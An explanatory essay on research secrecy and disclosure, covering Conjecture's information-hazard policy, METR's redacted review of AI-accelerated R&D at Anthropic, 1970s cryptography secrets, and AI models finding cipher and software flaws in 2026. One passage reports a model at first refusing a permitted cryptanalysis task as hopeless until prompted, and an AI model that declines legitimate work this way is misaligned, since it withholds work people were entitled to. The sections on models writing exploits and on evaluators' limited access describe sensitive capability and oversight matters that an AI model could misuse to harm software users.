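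The obvious examples are code and techniques that train networks faster. Conjecture also treated it as hazardous to reveal that it was using, or even interested in, a published technique for this purpose. The literature contains thousands of techniques, most of which achieve little, so a rival who knows which one a serious lab has picked can skip a lot of testing.

Each project has one of three levels.

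| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator, to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture or another safety organisation | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

The coordinator was Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, who had access to every secret. When a project began, he and the project's leader discussed what it covered, what people had already written about it, who knew about it and who needed to know. Any new project that could conceivably improve capabilities was to start as secret. Any employee could also ask for a project to start that way, and Leahy had to justify a refusal.

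The project then got an access document, which listed everyone who knew the secret and any facts they could mention more widely. To add someone, a member spoke to the project's leader and then told all the other members. Leahy decided the matter if anyone objected, and he could veto an addition even if nobody did, though he was supposed to do so only if he had private information about the person. Members were to discuss secrets aloud and avoid writing them down. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including an executive, would lose their job. Leahy judged whether a leak was deliberate, but if he was the suspect, the next person in a fixed line of succession judged it instead.

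Conjecture's list of trusted outsiders was still a draft when it published the policy, and it was considering Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, among others. Consulting outsiders is a good idea because people who have worked on a project for a year are poorly placed to judge it, and an outsider has less to gain from secrecy or fame. But it also means showing a possibly hazardous result to several more people before deciding whether it is safe to share.

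MIRI wanted its researchers to talk freely among themselves and keep results only from outsiders. Conjecture also restricted what colleagues could tell one another. It knowingly gave up much of what Soares valued most, acknowledging in its notes on the policy that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot". It also expected secrecy to make its staff lonely, since most were immigrants who socialised mainly with one another, largely by talking about their projects. Conjecture considered giving people some open work alongside their secret work, or letting a trusted friend know a project's outline. This would have been kind, and also prudent, because an isolated employee is more likely to confide in someone.

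### The arithmetic of thirty people

Conjecture justified the barriers between colleagues with a short calculation. If each of n people keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, and they behave independently, the chance that nobody leaks is

P = p^n.

When 30 people know a secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and only 4% if each is 90% reliable. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. If only five people know, and each is 95% reliable, the chance that nobody leaks rises from 21% to 77%.

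Independence means that one person's discretion is unrelated to anyone else's. In a real company, discretion is correlated because colleagues share training and social circles. When the same conditions make everyone careful or everyone careless, leaks cluster, and the chance of having none is higher than the formula gives. In the extreme case, either all 30 people keep quiet or all 30 talk. If each is 95% reliable, the chance that nobody leaks is then 95% instead of 21%.

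The calculation also leaves out time, so it underestimates the risk of a leak. Suppose 99% is each person's chance of keeping quiet for one year. Thirty people then have a 74% chance of getting through the first year without a leak, but only a 40% chance of getting through three. Conjecture itself warned that secrets become harder to keep the longer they last and the more of them there are. The exact percentages are less reliable than the conclusion that fewer people should know, which holds because removing someone from the list can never make a leak more likely.

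The same multiplication makes release less likely. Suppose five people worked on a harmless project and each has a 90% chance of agreeing to release it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is only 59%, and publication also requires a strong majority of the outsiders. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one person can block a release that everyone else supports. Conjecture deliberately favored secrecy because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. It planned to review the policy every quarter and to rewrite the rules on starting levels after a trial of some months. A count of the harmless results that stayed private in that time would have been useful.

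### Anthropic's case-by-case review

Anthropic publishes much of its safety research and generally keeps its capability research private. In 2023 a reader of its safety plans asked whether it was separating the two correctly. Training on human feedback counted as safety research, but it had also made models more useful. And the Stanford group behind H3 had just released Hyena, another architecture intended to rival the transformer, and credited interpretability research with inspiring it.

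An Anthropic researcher replied that the company doesn't regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. For each release, it weighs the expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities. Difficult cases go through a formal review for information hazards. The researcher declined to discuss what Anthropic considers safe to publish, saying that a detailed discussion would be irresponsible.

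A review of this kind can release a harmless result that MIRI's default would have kept private, and hold back an interpretability result that a blanket rule would have let through. But outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is, because the same description would fit a company that blocks half its papers and one that blocks none. They also cannot tell whether a reviewer stopped a paper to prevent harm or to protect the company's lead, and this problem grows with the commercial value of the result.

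### METR's assessment and the redactions

Withholding a capability finding is also a problem when outsiders need it to judge whether a company is safe. Anthropic increasingly uses its own models to develop new ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, warned in September 2026 that this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control AI. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask how fast it is going, but publishing the figures could also show a rival how to speed up.

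Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, look at those figures. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. The data included training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

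METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

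Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that a program or another model can grade. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were as low as 1.3 times the old one or as high as three times. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

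The main public evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. But the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A reader with only the public figures could reasonably believe that almost nothing had changed. METR had further reasons to think otherwise, but it could not publish many of them.

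Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions also covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This may be its most important finding, because it concerns what happens next, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

### What an evaluator with private access can settle

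Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep this information private, and that rivals could use it to speed up their own research. That is plausible, and Conjecture's policy rested on the same idea, that knowing what works for a serious lab saves others from having to find out themselves.

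But a safety claim is of little use to people who cannot see the evidence for it. If a company publishes only the conclusion, outsiders cannot find a mistake in the reasoning, rerun the analysis with other assumptions or notice that someone left out an awkward result. They have to judge the company's honesty and competence instead of the evidence.

The usual reply is that a trusted evaluator can see the evidence and report on it without revealing it. METR's work at Anthropic shows that this can be valuable. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just under two, and the company added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated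 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, which no outsider could have established from that report alone.

METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

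An evaluator's approval is stronger evidence of safety when the evaluator was more likely to find a problem. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's safety claim hides a serious problem. The evaluator would find such a problem 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. If the evaluator reports no problem, the reader's estimate should fall from 20% to about 5%. If the company can refuse requests for evidence, and the evaluator would therefore find only 40% of serious problems, the same report should lower the estimate only to about 14%. Control over the evidence therefore matters even when the evaluator is honest.

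An evaluator's criticism of a company is easier to believe without evidence than its approval, because the company has no reason to encourage criticism. The finding that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed is hard to classify as either. It alarmed people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may have encouraged investors, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Private access also does not settle whether the secrecy was necessary. In an updated review of the February report, METR noted that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. In November it reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and told readers that they had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's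 conclusions and, if the company allowed it, report which redactions protected dangerous information.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report in late November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify, calling this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. Byrne (2026), replying the same day under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that can protect it. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report at all, suggested that the US Congress subpoena the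 company.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic says it is concerned that rivals will learn from the figures, but a handful of MPs reading them in confidence are not rivals. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, as Conjecture's arithmetic shows, but METR's staff had already seen the evidence. A committee would probably need technical advisers to understand much of the evidence, and they would have to be on the list too.

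For now, outside checking depends on the company's consent. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute in September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's AI rules, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of legal powers to get access to models. Without those powers, independent verification is much harder to achieve, because a company that can end an evaluator's access at any time has some influence over the evaluator even if it never does so.

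## Weaknesses found in encryption, in the 1970s and in 2026

MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic decided for themselves what to keep private. In cryptography, the science of protecting information with codes, intelligence agencies often have a say too. They want to read other countries' messages and protect their own, so a new way to break codes is most valuable to them while few people know it. IBM and the British government each kept an important discovery secret in the 1970s, and enough time has passed to see how both decisions turned out. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in encryption, and two labs had to make a similar decision in much less time.

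### IBM and differential cryptanalysis

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and government offices used for decades. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which mixes in part of the key and replaces small blocks of data according to fixed tables.

In 1974 the IBM team found a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, on ciphers like DES. The attacker gets the cipher to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the outputs differ. With a weak cipher, some output differences appear more often than they should, and with enough pairs the attacker can use this pattern to work out parts of the key. IBM chose the tables in DES to make such patterns rare.

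The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, already knew about the attack. At its request, IBM kept the attack and the reasons for choosing those tables secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing the reasons would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and let other countries catch up with the United States.

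The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990. It broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it well. Their best attack on all 16 rounds, from 1992, needed the encryptions of 2^47 (about 140 trillion) chosen messages.

### GCHQ and public-key encryption

With an ordinary cipher, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. Public-key encryption removes this requirement. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key, which decrypts it.

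James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that people could, in principle, exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical scheme in 1973, which relied on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key while others listen. GCHQ classified all three results and acknowledged them only in 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

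By then academics had reinvented them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's scheme. Much of the internet still uses it.

| Secret finding | Found | Published by outsiders | Approximate head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption (GCHQ) | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
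| Scheme using prime factors (GCHQ) | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key in the open (GCHQ) | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM) | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

This attack's 16 years of secrecy are weak evidence of how long attacks on ciphers usually stay secret. If others rediscover something at a constant rate, a single wait of 16 years is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an average wait of about four years to more than 600. The number of people looking is a better guide, as it is with software flaws. Very few academics studied ciphers in 1974, and those who did had no reason to think that this attack existed.

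### What the older secrets gained and lost

The NSA gained 16 years in which it could use differential cryptanalysis against foreign ciphers, although there is no public record of how much it did. IBM's customers lost little because DES already resisted the attack. Designers and users of other ciphers lost more. FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987, had no adequate protection against differential cryptanalysis, and Biham and Shamir broke its main version soon after they published the attack.

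Secrecy also made DES harder to trust. IBM could not explain the cipher's tables, so critics suspected for years that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. The eventual explanation was that the tables made the cipher stronger.

The secrecy may have delayed other discoveries. In 1993, three years after Biham and Shamir's paper, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published a different attack on DES, called linear cryptanalysis, which IBM's designers do not seem to have planned for. Someone might have found it much earlier if researchers had been studying attacks of this kind since 1974, though foreign intelligence services would have been studying them too.

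GCHQ gained less. Computers in 1973 were too slow for Cocks's scheme to be of much practical use, and the agency did little with it before the academics found it too. The public went without the scheme for a few years, but probably would not have used it much, because so few computers were connected to one another. Still, GCHQ's decision is harder to defend than IBM's. There is at least an argument for keeping an attack from those who would use it, since it can harm people who have never heard of it, but a new way to protect messages helps only the people who have it.

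### The attacks Anthropic published in July

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had so far offered only to selected organisations. The model had earlier found mistakes in how programmers use ciphers in their code, but these attacks exploited the mathematics of the ciphers themselves.

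HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for a computer to prove that a message or website is genuine. It is designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and most other public-key methods in use, but nobody has built one. The US standards agency, NIST, was considering HAWK as a future standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's underlying structure that roughly halves the effective length of the key. Breaking the smallest version, HAWK-256, should have taken about 2^64 steps. The new attack takes about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

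The other attack is on AES, the cipher that replaced DES and now protects most internet traffic. The version with the shortest key has 10 rounds, and cryptographers often practise on versions with fewer. The best attacks on seven rounds build an enormous table in advance and look up values in it. At one stage the attacker had to try 256 possibilities. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one attempt is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the overall gain is still a factor of between 200 and 800.

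Publishing these results carried little risk. Nobody was using HAWK, so the fix was to change it or choose another scheme. NIST publishes its candidates so that people will attack them, and an earlier candidate, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. The attack on AES does not work on the full cipher. It is impractical even against seven rounds, because the attacker needs encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years to collect at a trillion a second.

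In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this was the easy case, in which defenders can fix everything before attackers have anything to gain. Anthropic was still careful. It told HAWK's designers in June, shared advance copies with the US government and companies, and notified NIST's public mailing list when it released the results.

The account of how Mythos found the attacks was probably more useful to a rival than the attacks themselves, because it showed anyone with a strong model that this was worth trying. Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing. The researcher who guided the work on HAWK was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. On AES, the model at first refused to try because it judged the problem hopeless, and it made progress after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. Anthropic published the researcher's prompts and the model's reasoning at the decisive step. With three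 universities, it also released a set of test problems for measuring how well models attack ciphers.

That knowledge was already hard to contain, and cryptographers needed it too. They also needed time to prepare for many results that are slow to check. Mythos took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it came with code that recovers keys. Anthropic held back full details of several other results until it understood them better. These included a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the LEA cipher.

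Anthropic finished by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. It thought academics, companies and governments would have to work out the answer together.

### What the companies and governments have confirmed

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing what unreleased models could do. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update cannot simply correct them, and people will have to switch to different methods. According to the companies, NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

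Both companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public learned of the weaknesses on 2 December, when the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. On the same day, the NSA told those who run national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a significant threat. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call for a faster move.

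*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the discovery was new and valid. The NSA had briefed the centre, and Whitehouse did not say whether the centre's own experts had checked the mathematics. Still, a second government had publicly endorsed the finding, which is rare for a secret result.

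Anthropic and OpenAI said in their statement that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

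They said nothing about having paused any research.

### What anonymous sources say about a pause

The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this.

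On 6 December, Reuters cited two sources who said that Google had also paused, effectively halting its cryptography research in November. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. Geo News ran the story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that private talks between the government and the labs date back to the summer, but that it was unclear whether every lab had agreed to pause.

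Several news organisations have reported the request and nobody involved has denied it, so it probably happened, though the reports may share sources. The scope of the pause is uncertain. Anthropic published papers about post-quantum cryptography on 30 November, weeks after the pause supposedly began. It may have finished that work earlier, or the pause may cover only certain kinds of research.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to discussing it on the record. In a podcast quoted by Geo News, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it. His remarks show that OpenAI accepts a government role, but they do not confirm that the company stopped anything.

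According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering more permanent rules:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography research.
- The agency would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances are common for private employees who do secret government work, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One source told Reuters that some cryptographers might lose the right to read their own results if the results were classified.

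### Speculation about the missing details

The government and the labs published enough to alarm people but not enough for them to judge the danger. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) describes a confusing week in which people online speculated that RSA was completely broken and that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Neither the companies nor the US government had said which methods were affected, or whether the attacks broke them or only left them weaker than expected. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

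Part of the confusion arose because people mixed up two discoveries. Anthropic's papers of 30 November describe an attack on lattice-based cryptography, the family of methods behind some of the new post-quantum standards. The attack would need a quantum computer far larger than anyone can build. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026) describes how the rumours began. Researchers discussed the work at a closed meeting at MIT in November, and a cryptic post by an Anthropic researcher then led people to think that the company had broken encryption. Two days after the papers came out, the NSA warned about the other, unpublished weaknesses. Many readers connected the two, and Anthropic and OpenAI had to explain on 5 December that they were unrelated.

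The secrecy was also incomplete, because an agency that tells people which methods to abandon gives attackers an idea of where to look. Tsai collected early guesses from people who know the field. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought that the most common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method with shorter keys than RSA, was probably broken or much weaker than believed. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a better attack for quantum computers would not be urgent without a machine to run it on. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a private briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

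Valsorda thought RSA might still be acceptable for a while, so the two did not fully agree, and both could be wrong. But if Valsorda is right, a rival lab has learned, without stealing anything, which method to attack and what kind of attack to look for.

The NSA could have hidden more by urging everyone to switch because of quantum computers, as it had for years. That would have protected the secret better but probably worked less well as a warning. Organisations had heard that argument many times, and ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) gives the official American and British target for finishing the switch as the start of 2031, so a new and more immediate reason was likely to get more attention. But the agencies could have avoided some of the panic by explaining from the start that Anthropic's published papers had nothing to do with the warning.

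### Why two separate findings matter

One lab may find something by luck, but when two labs make similar findings within months, a third may well follow. The companies did not say that they had found the same weaknesses, though, and what the evidence shows depends on whether they did.

Biologists use a simple method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, and it helps here. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two labs search independently and find a and b weaknesses, with m in common, the estimated total is

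N = ab/m.

Suppose, for illustration, that each lab found four weaknesses and two were the same. The estimated total is 4 × 4/2, or eight, so each lab found half of them. A third lab that searched equally well would have a 50% chance of finding any particular weakness. The first two labs found six between them, so the third would have a 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98%, chance of finding at least one of them.

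If the first two labs had found only one weakness in common, the estimated total would rise to 16, including nine that nobody has found. The third lab's chance of finding any particular weakness would fall to 25%, but the first two labs would have seven to keep secret, and the chance that the third lab finds at least one of them would still be 87%.

The real numbers are secret and may be as low as one each, in which case the formula is useless. The labs' searches were also not fully independent. Their models learned from much of the same literature, so they will tend to find and miss the same weaknesses, which makes the formula underestimate how many remain. OpenAI's researchers could also have read Anthropic's July post. Both companies have some of the strongest models in the world, so their success does not mean that a lab with a much weaker model could do the same.

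Even so, the joint statement is a reason to doubt that this secret will last as long as IBM's. IBM hid its attack when few people were looking for one. In 2026 at least two companies had models that could find such weaknesses. VandeHei reports that Google, to a lesser extent, had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved.

### Theft, rediscovery and the case against a pause

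VandeHei reports that one reason for the NSA's request was some intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. The report relies on unnamed people, and no official has given this reason publicly. The concern is reasonable, because the labs are responsible for their own security and a working attack on common encryption would be an obvious target for any spy agency.

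In the head-start model, a pause lowers the leak rate, l, because research that nobody has done cannot leak. But a pause at American labs does not directly lower the rediscovery rate, r, which may be the larger of the two for this finding.

The difference matters because switching to new encryption takes so long. If the combined rate, r + l, is 1.5 a year, as the eight-month lag of open-weight models suggests, a secret still intact in early December 2026 has about a 43% chance of lasting until the end of June 2027, when the two labs expect to have moved their systems, and a 0.2% chance of lasting until the start of 2031, the official target for everyone else. With an average wait of 16 years, like IBM's, the chances would be about 97% and 78%. The true rate is probably in between, since a rival with an equally strong model still has to choose the right problem and spend heavily on it. But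 a plan that depends on keeping the secret until 2031 will probably fail unless the rate is close to the lower figure.

Some encrypted messages will still be at risk in 2031. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Better encryption protects only what people send after they switch, not what someone has already recorded. If a recorded diplomatic cable must stay private for 20 years, the attack would have to stay secret for that long.

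Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, made the best-known case against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess and fix the problem, but it opposes slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser argues that cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that no one can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few labs. Adversaries can make the same discoveries while legitimate researchers wait.

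Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and says so in the article. This calls for some caution, but the argument does not depend on trusting its author. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert quoted by Geo News, makes the same point more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up most of the lead in this field.

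The argument is strongest for research on the new standards. Governments are asking the world to move to a few post-quantum methods. If one of them has a serious flaw, it is far better to find it in 2027 than in 2032, when hospitals, banks and armies depend on that method. Otto (2026) observes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the ability to change methods quickly now matters more than faith in any one method. A pause that stops American labs from testing the new methods would be a serious mistake.

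It is weaker for research on the old methods. Once people have decided to abandon elliptic curves, defenders learn almost nothing from a faster attack on them, while a thief has something more valuable to steal. It would be sensible to pause only the work on improving those attacks. That pause could still hide how urgent the switch is, so the labs would need to keep measuring roughly how good their models are at such attacks. Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and discovery does not quite settle this, because someone can steal a discovery that the lab has not disclosed.

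Seeing every important result first would help the NSA warn defenders, but it would also help the agency read other countries' messages, an ability that the secret it shared with IBM protected. In the 1970s the NSA let others go on designing ciphers without knowing about the danger, but in 2026 it told the public to stop using vulnerable methods, which gave up some of the attack's value for spying.

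### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

In June 2024, AI governance researchers had proposed a process for situations like this. They called it coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities and modelled it loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. A finder, such as a lab or an independent researcher, sends a coordinator in the US government evidence of a dangerous capability. The coordinator assesses the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, including government agencies responsible for particular risks, other AI companies and the firms that supply computing power. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out.

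The proposal asked Congress to choose the coordinator and give it clear legal powers. Groups of agencies would agree in advance who would handle each kind of risk, and labs would keep plans for responding to a dangerous discovery. Some reports would be compulsory, building on a 2023 order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to share test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

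Much of what happened in 2026 followed the same pattern. The labs tested models before release, told the government early and agreed with it on what to make public. Officials briefed some of the companies and a foreign agency that would have to respond. The public warning included practical instructions. The process went fairly well, considering that two companies and several agencies seem to have largely improvised it.

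The biggest difference was that the proposal's coordinator passes information to defenders and has no power to stop a lab's research, while in 2026 the NSA received reports, advised defenders and, according to the anonymous accounts, asked the finders to stop working. Breaking codes is also part of the NSA's job. A coordinator in a civilian agency could have asked the NSA for technical advice without leaving it in charge of the whole process.

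One practical objection is VandeHei's argument that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis. Another is that adding an agency raises the risk of a leak, but a handful of civilian officials is a small addition to a group that already includes staff at several companies and two governments. Involving someone who gains nothing from keeping an attack secret would be worth that risk.

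The process in 2026 also had no public rules. Outsiders did not know what the labs had to report, how long officials could delay a warning or how a researcher could challenge a request to stop. A lab can in principle refuse a request, unlike a formal secrecy order, but refusing is hard for a company that needs the government's goodwill. Published rules would let outsiders check whether the agency had asked for more than it needed.

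Someone who finds a software flaw may usually publish it after a deadline, often 90 days. A deadline that short would be reckless when the fix takes years. A better rule might tie publication to progress on the fix, for example by releasing the methods once nearly all internet traffic uses encryption that they cannot break. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said what would lead them to publish. IBM had no such condition either, and its method stayed secret until someone else discovered it.

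## Claude Mythos Preview: a powerful model offered first to defenders

A lab that finds a dangerous ability in its own model can keep the weights on its servers and give a few people access that it can revoke. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attacks on HAWK and AES. Anthropic offered it first to organisations that maintain important software, hoping they would fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar model.

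### How Anthropic discovered the ability

Public tests of hacking ability were too easy to show what Mythos could do, so Anthropic had it look for unknown flaws in real software and write exploits for them. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

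A single flaw often gives an attacker only a small foothold, such as the ability to overwrite one piece of memory, and a serious attack combines several. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that Mythos could carry out the whole process. They tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos ran its own code in the engine in 21 cases, and no other model did so in any case with the same tools. On ExploitGym, a broader set of 898 flaws, Mythos succeeded 157 times, compared with 15 times for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from February.

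Anthropic ran these trials on its own models, but outsiders also found a large improvement. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called Mythos a step up from earlier models. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May a newer version completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Epoch AI collected about fifteen benchmarks and also concluded, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, that Mythos was a major advance in writing exploits.

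Like Mosk, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's technical post, attributes the ability to general improvement rather than targeted training. Outsiders cannot check this, but it is plausible, because much of the skill needed to repair a program also helps in breaking into it. If it is true, Anthropic could hardly have avoided the discovery by choosing a different project, since coding is one of the main things its customers pay for. Anthropic would also have had no special method to keep secret, and any rival whose models became much better at coding would probably end up with one that is good at hacking too.

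### Who got access, and on what terms

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to it and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

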